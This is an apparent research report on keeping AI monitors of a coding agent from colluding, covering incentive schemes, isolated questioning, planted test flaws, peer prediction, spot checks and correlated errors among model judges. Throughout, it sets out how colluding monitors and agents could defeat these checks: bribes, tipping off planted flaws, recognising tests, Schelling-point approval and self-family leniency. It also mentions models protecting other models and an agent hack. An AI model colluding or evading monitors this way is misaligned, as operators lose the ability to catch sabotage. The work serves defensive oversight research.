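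The arbitrator has to pay the parties for honest answers. Suppose it wants to hide the evidence every time. A party with a hand of 1 expects to win half the time, so it demands 0.505 points. The arbitrator can't see the hands, so it must pay that much to anyone who claims to have a 1. Both parties will claim this, so the arbitrator pays a total of 1.01 points for a deal worth 1.

A more selective arbitrator does no better. Stapenhurst and Clausen show that it must pay each party at least

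1.01 × (1/2 − the probability that this party has the higher hand and the monitor reports).

One of the two parties always has the higher hand, so if the arbitrator hides the evidence in a share *a* of cases, the two payments add up to at least 1.01 × [1 − (1 − *a*)] = 1.01*a*. Hiding the evidence brings in only *a*, so the arbitrator always loses money. The result covers any bargaining procedure, including repeated offers and auctions, because an arbitrator could imitate any of them.

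### Why the cost is one half

The hidden number doesn't change the operator's cost. If the monitor has hand *x* and the agent a lower hand *z*, the monitor wins when *y* is at least *z*/*x*, which has probability 1 − *z*/*x*. This probability averages *x*/2 over all the agent's possible hands, and 1/4 when also averaged over the monitor's hands. The agent also wins with probability 1/4, so the operator pays in half of all cases. The operator can bring the cost as close to 1/2 as it likes by reducing the bonus below 0.01.

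No other scheme can cost less than 1/2 point. Any scheme that stops all bribes must stop the equal split, so with some hands the agent or the monitor must refuse it, even if both would accept with all other hands. Suppose the agent refuses with its best 10% of hands. It does so only if the operator pays it more than half a point on average when it holds them. These hands appear in 10% of all possible pairs, so this costs more than 0.05 points. Next, suppose the monitor refuses with its best 10% of hands, given that the agent still accepts with its other 90%. That covers another 9% of pairs and costs more than 0.045 points.

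The refusals must continue until they cover every pair, because monitors holding any leftover hands could make the deal among themselves. The groups of pairs don't overlap, and their shares add up to 100%. Each group costs the operator more than half a point per pair, so the total, weighted by those shares, is also more than half a point.

The argument assumes two colluders whom the operator can reward but not fine. Stapenhurst and Clausen also work out the minimum for other arrangements:

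| Who receives secret information | Lowest cost of deterring a bribe worth 1 |
|---|---|
| Nobody (fixed reward) | 1 |
| One party, with two possible messages | 0.75 |
| One party, with any number of messages | 0.632 (1 − 1/*e*) |
| Both parties | 0.5 |
| All of *n* parties | 1/*n* |

If the operator could impose unlimited fines on one party, the cost could fall almost to zero.

The last row is promising for panels. If a single flag blocks a change, an agent has to bribe all three monitors, so the deal has four parties. An equal share is a quarter of a point, so the operator can get somebody to refuse for about half of what it would pay with one monitor. But the result assumes that all the monitors find the same evidence. Stapenhurst and Clausen leave open what to pay when only some of them report it.

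### Rewarding an agent for getting caught

An agent that earns points when a monitor finds a flaw has less reason to avoid flaws. The 2026 paper addresses this by changing the odds of the card draws. In its example, a developer wants to build a hotel worth about £10 million. Spending £2 million on wildlife habitats would reduce the chance that an auditor finds evidence against the project from 35% to 10%. The developer will spend the money only if the average payout after a bad report is at most £2.1 million, but the ordinary card scheme pays £2.525 million. Drawing the developer's hands from a worse distribution and the auditor's from a better one lowers the payout to £2.1 million and raises the total cost by only about 1%, to £5.089 million.

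The basic scheme assumes that a monitor can hide evidence but not invent it. However, a language model that earns points for flags may invent problems, so the operator would have to reward only evidence it can check, such as a test that the new code fails.

### How colluders could beat the card scheme

The scheme stops working if the parties can prove to each other which cards they hold. Stapenhurst and Clausen suggest giving each player a deck of fake cards, so that showing a card proves nothing, much as fake credentials protect voters. For AI monitors, the operator could generate convincing false instructions with different numbers. That wouldn't help if an outside vendor can prove exactly what its model read, or if the models can inspect each other's code.

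The parties could also agree not to look at their numbers. Each would then compare half a point from the deal with about a quarter of a point from a report, and accept the deal. This is hard to prevent because an operator can put the number in a model's instructions but can't easily make the model take it into account.

Repeated dealings also weaken this approach. A party with the best possible hand gains only 0.005 points by refusing an equal split, while a lasting partnership would earn each side about 0.25 points more per case than honest reporting, so a reputation for accepting deals could easily be worth more than any single refusal. Stapenhurst and Clausen suggest assigning monitors at random or combining several cases into one game. Clearing the monitors' memories between cases might also help, if the partnership depends on memory.

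The operator must also keep its word, because it has an incentive to announce generous prizes and then deal bad hands. Ortner and Chassang's scheme has the same problem, which they propose reducing by fixing the total wage budget before dividing it. Stapenhurst and Clausen hope cryptography could replace the dealer, as it does in protocols for playing poker without one. They expect methods from receipt-free voting to keep players from proving which hands they hold.

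Finally, the colluders must weigh risks roughly as the model assumes. A party that dislikes risk may prefer a guaranteed bribe to a chance at a prize, in which case the operator would have to offer larger prizes. The theory also assumes that no arbitrator can threaten anyone who turns down a deal.

### What a model could receive as payment

These theories are about people and firms, who value money. Applying them to AI models requires an equivalent of money, and the possibilities in this table are inferences rather than findings.

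| Possible payment | As a reward from the operator | As a bribe from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | A higher score for evidence that proves correct | A generous grade, if the agent later grades the monitor |
| Continued deployment | Keeping reliable monitors in service | Help in avoiding replacement, if the agent has any say in it |
| Favours between models | None that is obvious | A lenient review when the roles are reversed |
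| Money for the vendor | A bonus in the contract | A side payment from another vendor |

Paying the vendor fits the theory best, because people at the vendor decide how the monitor behaves and can respond to a contract. Bittensor's validators, who operate AI graders, already change their methods when copying pays better.

For the other three, the operator controls most of what the agent could offer, an advantage that a government fighting corruption lacks. If the agent never grades its own monitors and has no influence over which models stay in service, it has little to bribe them with. Ortner and Chassang mention related work by Baliga and Sjöström on agents who have no resources of their own and can bribe only with what the principal pays them. Randomising that payment makes their promises less reliable.

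Training reward differs from a wage because the monitor that decides a case doesn't receive anything. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to do what scored well. To use the card scheme, an operator would probably have to train the monitor on many cases with different hands, giving the prizes as training reward. The monitor might then learn to refuse deals. But if the operator trained the agent and the monitor together, they might instead learn to make a deal regardless of their hands, since that would get both of them more reward. This is the same as agreeing not to look at the cards, and it seems a serious obstacle to using the scheme on models that learn together.

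Existing evidence on how models respond to incentives is not encouraging. Neither warnings nor ending rewards reliably stopped models from colluding, and graders became more lenient when they knew the consequences of a low score. A reward might therefore shift a monitor's verdicts in a direction the operator didn't intend.

### Models without a price

A more basic objection is that incentives may not influence a model with fixed goals at all. Ortner and Chassang assume that a monitor never benefits from lying unless it is bribed, but a monitor that favours the bad change for its own reasons does. If it expects to lose 4 points by lying but values the change at 10, it will approve the change without a bribe. The operator could raise the expected loss above 10, but if the monitor cares about the outcome and not about points, no penalty in points will deter it. The models that protected other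 models without instructions may have been closer to this case than to bribery.

Fixed goals can also help the operator. A monitor firmly committed to honest reporting will refuse any bribe, so rewarding it is unnecessary. Private incentives are useful only for monitors that care about rewards and would lie for a large enough one, and nobody knows how many AI monitors are like that.

An operator could look for bribes by giving otherwise identical monitors different incentives on comparable cases. If the better-rewarded monitors flag more real flaws, the incentives are having an effect. If all the monitors flag the same share, either nobody is offering bribes or the rewards don't matter to the monitors, and the operator can't tell which from flag rates alone.

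## Questioning isolated graders and scoring their answers

When an operator can't tell from flag rates whether its monitors are honest, it can test what they say. Detectives do this with suspects who have prepared a joint alibi. They question each suspect in a separate room and compare the answers.

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) formalized this idea in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*. Two *provers* with unlimited computing power try to convince a *verifier* that a statement is true. Before the questioning, they can agree on any strategy and share random numbers. Once it starts, neither can message the other or see the other's questions. Sealed verdicts do little against monitors that made a plan beforehand, but this method assumes the provers have a plan, so it also works on two copies of the same model.

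### Catching a false claim with two questions

Suppose provers A and B claim they can colour four points with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Every pair of points is linked, so the claim is false. The verifier picks one of the six links at random and asks A for the colours of its two ends. It then picks one of those ends at random and asks B for that point's colour. The provers pass if A names two different colours and B's answer matches A's.

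A single prover that heard both questions would always pass, by naming two different colours and then repeating one of them. Separated provers can't do this. B hears only the name of a point, so its plan has to fix a colour for each of the four points. With three colours, at least two points must share one. Say points 1 and 4 are both red. The verifier asks A about the link between them with probability 1/6. If A answers "red and red", the provers fail immediately. If A names two different colours, at least one of them contradicts B's plan, and the verifier asks B about that end with probability at least 1/2. Any plan therefore fails with probability at least

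1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12.

Shared random numbers don't help the provers, because they only let them choose among plans that each fail with probability at least 1/12. If the verifier asks 100 pairs of questions, one pair after another, the provers pass every time with probability at most (11/12)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.017%.

The test depends on strict isolation. If A could use one bit per round to tell B whether the verifier had asked about the link between points 1 and 4, the provers would never fail, because B would call point 4 blue when the verifier had asked about that link and red otherwise. A verifier can make such signaling harder by questioning both provers at the same time.

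Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that two separated provers can convince a verifier even of claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long, too long for the verifier to read. A single prover can convince the verifier only of claims that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory. Researchers believe this is a much smaller class.

Ben-Or and colleagues also used separation to build a commitment that is secure against unlimited computing power, which an ordinary two-party commitment can't be. The provers share a secret random number *r*, which is 0, 1 or 2. To seal a bit *m*, prover A receives a coin toss from the verifier and returns *r* + *m* after heads or −*r* + *m* after tails, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. Prover B later opens the commitment by revealing *r*. The verifier can't work out *m* before then, because *r* is random. To change the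 bit, B would need to tell a different lie about *r* after heads than after tails. B never learns the coin toss, so its lie succeeds at most half the time, and 20 repetitions reduce that to about one in a million. An operator that worries about monitors breaking its hash function could in principle rely on isolation instead.

### Why most grading tasks don't fit

The colouring test works because nobody can describe a false colouring without a contradiction, and the verifier knows where to look for it. But reviewers can falsely claim that a code change is safe and still give consistent answers. Suppose two reviewers have agreed to ignore a backdoor. The operator asks one what a function does and the other what a particular line in it does. Both have read the same code, so they can describe everything except the backdoor truthfully, and their answers will match.

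The 1991 theorem would apply if the company had written down exactly what its payment software must do and a formal proof existed that the new code does it. But if that proof were reasonably short, an ordinary proof-checking program could check it, and the operator wouldn't need to question anyone. Most verdicts about quality or safety have no formal proof of any length. Questioning monitors separately can still expose invented facts, such as the results of a test that nobody ran, if the monitors didn't agree on the details beforehand.

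### Planted cases

An operator can also ask questions whose answers it already knows. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of a restaurant. Ann hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one without counting. If she pays a fixed wage, he has no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob now has to count the money to know which answer will get him paid.

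Airport security managers similarly add images of bombs to the X-ray screens that inspectors watch. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, mixes in images whose quality is already known.

Rahman's general version has a worker as well as a monitor, and the principal occasionally tells the worker in secret to shirk. In code review, the operator might secretly ask the agent to plant a flaw in 10% of its changes, and would not let those changes go live. Suppose reading a change carefully takes a monitor effort worth 1 point. The monitor receives 10 points for flagging a planted flaw, 1.11 points for approving any other change, and nothing for a wrong answer.

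| What the monitor does | Average reward | After the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 1 | 1 |
| Flags everything unread | 1 | 1 |
| Reads and reports truthfully | 2 | 1 |

Slightly larger rewards make reading the best choice. Planting fewer flaws causes less disruption but requires larger rewards. If only 1% of changes contain a planted flaw, the monitor has to receive 100 points for finding one.

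If an operator copied this contract exactly, a monitor would get no reward for flagging a flaw that the agent introduced on its own. This doesn't matter in Rahman's model, because the worker never shirks without authorisation, knowing it would lose its pay if the monitor reported it. But coding agents also make honest mistakes, so the operator would need engineers to check the flags on changes without planted flaws and reward the correct ones.

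### When the agent gives the plant away

Rahman acknowledges that the contract isn't robust to collusion. The worker can tell the monitor what the principal asked for, and then neither has to make an effort. On a panel, the agent could tell the monitor which flaws the operator requested. The monitor would flag those, approve everything else and collect its full reward without reading any code. The operator would see a perfect record on planted cases, while any sabotage the agent added on its own would go through.

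Rahman's draft offers a partial fix. When the principal has told the worker to shirk, the principal also pays the worker if the monitor wrongly reports that the worker did its job. The worker then has a reason to mislead the monitor, so the monitor can't trust a free hint, though it could still buy the information. Rahman adds that collusion-proof incentives become possible with a second worker.

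A simpler fix follows the restaurant example, where Ann took the money herself, so nobody else had a secret to share. An operator's software could insert the flaw after the agent has finished, without telling the agent. The agent then couldn't point out planted flaws to the monitor, but it might still be able to point out its own sabotage. A monitor that let through only the flaws the agent had pointed out would again catch every planted flaw.

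### When a monitor recognises a test

A monitor that can recognise planted cases by itself can behave well on those and badly on the rest without the agent's help. The better it tells the two apart, the more misleading the results can be. Suppose the monitor can correctly classify at most 75% of an equal mix of planted and real flaws, where guessing would get 50%. The total variation distance between planted and real cases is then 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, so the monitor's miss rate on real flaws can exceed its miss rate on planted flaws by at most 50 percentage points. If it misses 5% of the planted flaws, it might miss up to 55% of the real ones.

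Colluding models that knew about activation probes became harder to catch, which is some evidence that models adapt to being checked. But those models were explicitly warned, so the result doesn't show how often a monitor would recognise a well-disguised planted test case.

The operator can make planted flaws more realistic by reusing flaws that engineers once found in the company's own code. Famous public bugs are a poor choice because a model may remember them from training. The operator can also ask other models to separate planted flaws from real ones. If they succeed, the planted flaws are too obvious, but a more capable monitor might recognize them as planted even if these models can't.

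### Paying graders for informative agreement

*Peer prediction* rewards each grader based on how its report compares with other graders' reports, so it does not need known answers. The simplest version rewards two graders whenever they agree, but they can then get the maximum reward by approving everything. More refined versions subtract the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader approves and flags.

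Suppose half of all changes are bad and two careful graders each judge 90% of changes correctly, making independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. The table compares this with two ways graders could avoid the work.

| What both graders do | Agreement | Expected by chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
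| Review carefully | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Flag changes with an odd number of lines | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The correction works against graders that always approve. But counting lines earns more than careful reviewing, although it says nothing about the code.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this problem affects every payment rule that uses only the graders' reports and doesn't rely on knowing the pattern of honest reports in advance. Their main example is students who grade each other's essays and can see the length or the number of grammatical mistakes at a glance. Such a rule can't distinguish reports of an essay's quality from reports of its length, and for any such rule there are situations in which every grader does better by reporting the easily observed feature. In some experiments with people, participants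 reported truthfully, but in another they colluded on uninformative answers.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model called the *expert* estimates how likely one model's answer is, before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert read scores

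log Pr(other answer | this answer) − log Pr(other answer).

If the expert considers another grader's answer four times as likely after reading yours, you score log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The idea is that an informative answer helps predict what other graders will say, including their mistakes.

The team first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters and without using any correct answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters. In a separate test, ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the gap was a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies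 more on the answers it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and scores lower.

A larger expert isn't necessarily better. When the expert had 7 billion parameters, its scores correlated negatively with whether the answers were correct (−0.16), while the correlation for an ordinary judge of that size was 0.24. The correlation between scores and accuracy also depended on the subject. It was 0.80 across topics in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge.

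Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. But the theorem assumes that each model has a single private answer to report, the kind of assumption Gao and colleagues criticised. It also covers only one deceiver at a time, not collusion. An experiment used four copies of one model as participants. A 7-billion-parameter expert penalised a lone deceiver, but when two or three of the four were deceptive, it rewarded them over the honest copies. A much smaller expert generally still favoured honesty, though its results were less clear with three deceivers. A small expert may therefore help, but there is no guarantee against a colluding majority. A group that had agreed on the same false answer would probably be a harder test than copies prompted to deceive.

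### A bribe that costs nothing

Rewarding agreement also makes graders easier to bribe. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a scheme by Andrew Miller in which a briber promises to compensate anyone who votes for the briber's side and loses. If enough voters accept, that side wins and the briber owes nothing.

Suppose the operator pays each of three graders 10 points for voting with the majority. The agent wants them to approve a bad change, so it promises 11 points to any grader that votes to approve if the majority flags the change. A grader then faces these rewards:

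| The other two graders | It flags | It approves |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 10 | 11 |
| One flags, one approves | 10 | 10 |
| Both approve | 0 | 10 |

Approving never earns less than flagging. If all three approve, each receives 10 points from the operator and nothing from the agent.

The middle row shows a weakness of the bribe on a small panel. One grader could take the bribe while the other two flag the change, and neither of those two would gain by switching. The agent would then owe 11 points. It can prevent this by also giving each grader that approves 1 point whatever the result, for a total of 3 points, which makes approving strictly better. In a large group, a single vote rarely decides the outcome, so the agent hardly needs to offer the extra point.

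Commit-reveal doesn't stop the scheme, because the agent makes its promise before anyone votes and each grader can see that approving is the better choice without knowing the other verdicts. When the graders publish their openings, the agent can also verify whom it would have to pay, which makes the promise more believable. Keeping individual verdicts secret permanently would help more. If the majority flagged the change, a grader that had also flagged it could falsely claim the bribe and receive 10 points from the operator plus 11 from the agent, while a grader that had really approved would get only the 11.

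Among other repairs, Buterin considers having the operator take a large deposit from every grader and keep it if the grader votes with the minority. The briber then has to promise more than the deposit, but still pays nothing if the scheme succeeds. The deposit therefore helps only if no briber can credibly promise that much, which may be the case for AI agents with little to offer. Buterin also argues that Bitcoin-style mining has the same weakness and has survived anyway, perhaps because enough participants are altruistic. The payoff table may therefore overstate how easily such a bribe would work.

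Removing the payment for agreement solves only part of the problem. Dal Bó (2007) showed that an outsider can manipulate a committee at no cost if it can reward decisive votes differently from others. Suppose each of three monitors values stopping a bad change at 10 points, and two approvals are enough to pass it. The agent offers 11 points for an approval that decides the result and 1 point for any other. Each monitor does better by approving, whatever the others do, so all three approve. No single vote is then decisive, and the agent pays only 3 points. If the operator requires unanimity, every approval of a successful change is decisive, because any one monitor could have blocked it. The same offer then costs the agent 33 points, which is another reason to let a single flag stop a change.

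### Rechecking a sample

Operators can usually get a few trusted verdicts, for example by having engineers review some changes. Gao and colleagues compared two ways of using these *spot checks*. The first adds them to peer prediction. The second drops peer prediction and rewards a grader for agreeing with the trusted verdict when there is one, and otherwise gives a fixed reward.

The simpler method needs fewer checks. Take the two careful graders again and suppose that the engineers are always right. With the same correction for chance, a careful grader scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on a spot check, while a line-counter scores 0. If a careful review costs 0.04 points of effort, the necessary probability *p* of a check is

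*p* = 0.04 / (0.4 − 0) = 10%.

Now suppose the operator uses peer prediction for the unchecked changes. Those payments favour counting lines, by 0.50 to 0.32, so the spot checks have to outweigh that advantage as well. Careful review is the better arrangement for the graders only if

0.4*p* + 0.32(1 − *p*) − 0.04 ≥ 0.5(1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be at least 38%. Gao and colleagues proved that, under fairly natural conditions, adding any of the peer-prediction methods they examined never reduces the number of checks needed.

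Spot checks alone do better because they don't make one grader's reward depend on another's report. A grader that expects the rest of the panel to count lines still earns more by reviewing carefully. The conditional bribe also no longer works, because a grader that expects the others to approve would get nothing from the agent and could still fail a spot check. The agent would have to pay each grader a real bribe. The approach has some practical support, since two of the three researchers and their colleagues had already used a grading system of this kind successfully in a large class for three years.

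### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how such measures work together comes from a field experiment on human auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay private firms to audit them every year. The regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their certificates, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Factories could still buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), less than it cost to take the measurements.

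Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a reform on 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
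- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The reform reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. In response, the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms filed fewer false reports under the new one. This suggests that the reform changed auditors' behaviour rather than attracting more honest firms.

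The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. The only evidence that accuracy pay helped on its own is non-experimental. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Rechecks alone provide weak incentives if a factory can still choose a lenient auditor, and higher pay alone does little if the factory can still bribe the auditor.

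Most of this applies fairly directly to a panel of AI monitors. The operator, rather than the agent or its developer, should choose the monitors and control their rewards. Whoever repeats a review should also be independent, as the engineering colleges were, since they never audited these factories. A second copy of the same monitor would be a poor substitute. But Gujarat's auditors were businesses that wanted money and future work, and an AI monitor may not respond to such incentives at all.

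Rechecking is also hard to scale. A company that merges 30,000 changes a day would have to repeat 6,000 reviews to match Gujarat's 20%. It can check fewer if it raises the stakes of each check, but that makes rare sabotage harder to find. Random checks are better at exposing habitual leniency than a single bad approval. If each change has a 10% chance of being rechecked, a monitor that passes 20 bad changes has an 88% chance of being caught at least once, compared with 10% for a monitor that passes only one.

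## Coordination that needs no messages

Isolation can't prevent monitors from agreeing because they are similar. Suppose an operator blocks all communication among its three code reviewers during a case. If all three are copies of one model and read the same change, they will still usually return the same verdict, because the same weights process the same text. Random sampling makes copies differ sometimes, mostly on borderline cases. Verdicts also overlap between models from different developers, since these models learned from much of the same public text and may have acquired the same habits.

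### Settling on a default

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two couldn't talk beforehand. A majority chose Grand Central Terminal, and nearly all chose noon. These are Schelling points, which people choose because they expect others to choose them.

Monitors could do the same with verdicts. Suppose an operator pays two isolated monitors 10 points each if their verdicts match and nothing if they differ:

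| | Second monitor approves | Second monitor flags |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor approves | 10 each | 0 each |
| First monitor flags | 0 each | 10 each |

Matching on "flag" earns the same 10 points as matching on "approve". But if 98% of changes are harmless, "approve" is the usual verdict, and each monitor can predict that the other will choose it. If a monitor assigns probability *p* to its partner approving, its expected score is 10*p* points for approving and 10(1 − *p*) for flagging. With *p* = 0.98, that is 9.8 points against 0.2. A bonus for flagging a real flaw would have to exceed 9.6 points to change the monitor's choice.

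An obvious flaw would lower *p*, because the partner has probably seen it too. A subtle flaw would hardly lower it, so the monitors would approve the changes where a second opinion matters most, even if neither wants a bad change to go live. Rewarding each monitor for agreeing with an engineer's spot check instead of with its partner removes this incentive, but not a habit of approving that the monitors acquired in earlier training.

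### How correlation shrinks a panel

The *error correlation* ρ between two monitors is 0 if they make mistakes independently and 1 if they always make the same ones. If *n* equally accurate monitors all have the same correlation with each other, their average error is as noisy as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent monitors. This is the panel's effective size.

| Error correlation | 3 monitors | 9 monitors | 30 monitors | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
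|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 30 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The nine judges that Kohli tested had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if the judges were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

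Stronger models' errors can overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

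The effective size describes the noise in an average, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. An operator that stops a change after a single flag needs to know how often all the monitors miss the same flaw. For two monitors with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula:

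joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If two monitors each miss 10% of bad changes, the chance that both miss the same bad change is 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That is 1% if the monitors are independent and about 6% if the correlation is 0.56.

### Do different model families help?

Using different model families usually lowers the correlation, but not by much. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of AI judges to check product data for online shops, measured an average correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between families. Its panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. However, among Hossain and colleagues' open-weight judges, models of the same family overlapped more than others on one dataset and less on another.

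Lowering the correlation may also have little effect on the joint miss rate. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

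For two monitors that each miss 10%, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 4.2% at a correlation of 0.36 and 3.3% at 0.26. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving each monitor's miss rate lowers the joint rate to 2.0%. A more accurate monitor from the same family can therefore be a better addition than a weaker one from another family, at least against honest mistakes.

Company names also don't reliably show which models are alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

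An operator can measure some of the overlap in models' errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "this change can lose a payment" and "this change cannot lose a payment". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the test found 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers. It can't detect shared errors when both models are consistently wrong, as colluding monitors would be.

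### Failures under attack

These correlations come from ordinary cases, but Zanolini measured which monitors fail together when someone is trying to fool them. Twelve small monitors checked payments, one for each combination of four models and three sources: the invoice e-mail, the company's vendor record and the supplier's web portal. Zanolini then tested what best predicted which pairs of monitors would fail together, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

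| Possible predictor | Rank correlation with failing together |
|---|---|
| Reading the same source | 0.698 |
| Same source or same model family | 0.633 |
| Same model family | 0.010 |
| Making the same errors on ordinary cases | −0.113 |

The last row shows how an operator could overestimate the effective panel size. Monitors with low measured correlation on everyday payments could still fail together under attack.

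Part of the result follows from the design, because a forged invoice could only mislead the monitors that read it. But using different models gave almost no protection against a forged invoice. In a smaller test outside the registered plan, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged the same 1,020 combinations of case and source, and all three were wrong exactly when the source contained forged data.

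Zanolini studied one artificial payment task, and the monitors weren't trying to collude. Copies that share a plan to approve certain payments might fail together regardless of which source they read.

### Leniency towards a monitor's own family

A monitor may also judge an agent leniently if the agent is built on a related model. This needs no agreement, since the monitor may rate familiar work as more convincing.

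To measure such leniency, an operator has to separate it from answer quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open-weight families choose between answers from those families. Qwen's answers were better on average and Yi's were worse, so comparing how each judge treated its own family with how it treated the others made the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge almost neutral. When Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

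Familiarity seems to explain much of this. On average, judges assigned each word or word fragment about twice as high a probability in their own family's answers as in other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity caused the effect. If it did, hiding the author's name would help little, because the wording would still be familiar.

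Newer commercial models show similar leniency. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families were modestly less likely to call their own family's answers unacceptable. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than other judges did, but that figure includes answers the judges wrote themselves.

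How the operator presents the work also affects a monitor's judgment. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rated the same action as safer when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presented it in a new one. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect. These findings are another reason to start each review in a fresh conversation.

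METR had a related problem when it used AI to investigate the hack by OpenAI's agents. Hall and Thompson quote its warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" under review. A model from another company might have done the same. Hall and Thompson are only beginning to study whether models can faithfully audit other models from the same company.

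### Drexler's argument and the replies

Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that operators can readily prevent collusion among many AI systems, even very capable ones. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument, which he first published in a 2019 report. Drexler lists conditions that make collusion fragile and notes that good engineering often creates them anyway. For example, an operator that wants reliable answers already has a reason to use several different critics. The right-hand column below applies his conditions to a panel of monitors.

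| Condition that makes collusion fragile | Can an operator create it on a panel? |
|---|---|
| Many participants | Yes, but copies may act as one |
| A single defector can spoil the plan | Yes, if one flag stops a change |
| Different histories and objectives | Partly, since developers use similar training data |
| Limited communication | Yes, if it hosts the monitors itself |
| One-off decisions that others can't observe | Yes, by clearing memories and hiding verdicts |
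| No shared knowledge of the situation | Partly, by hiding who is on the panel |

Suppose each monitor has a 10% chance of breaking an agreement to approve a bad change, and one flag is enough to stop the change. If the monitors decide independently, an agreement among three survives 73% of the time, and an agreement among 20 survives 12%. If the 20 are copies that all make the same decision, their agreement survives 90%, so Drexler's argument depends heavily on independence.

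Critics doubt that the monitors would be independent. Language models learn from much of what people have written, so they share a lot of knowledge. Very capable systems might also predict each other well enough to cooperate whenever they expect the others to. Their goals wouldn't have to match, because systems with different goals can still gain from cooperating.

Another reply concerns the models' decision procedures. Suppose two monitors would both like a bad change to go live, and the operator rewards a monitor for flagging it. The table shows what one monitor receives:

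| | Other monitor approves | Other monitor flags |
|---|---|---|
| It approves | 5 | 0 |
| It flags | 8 | 2 |

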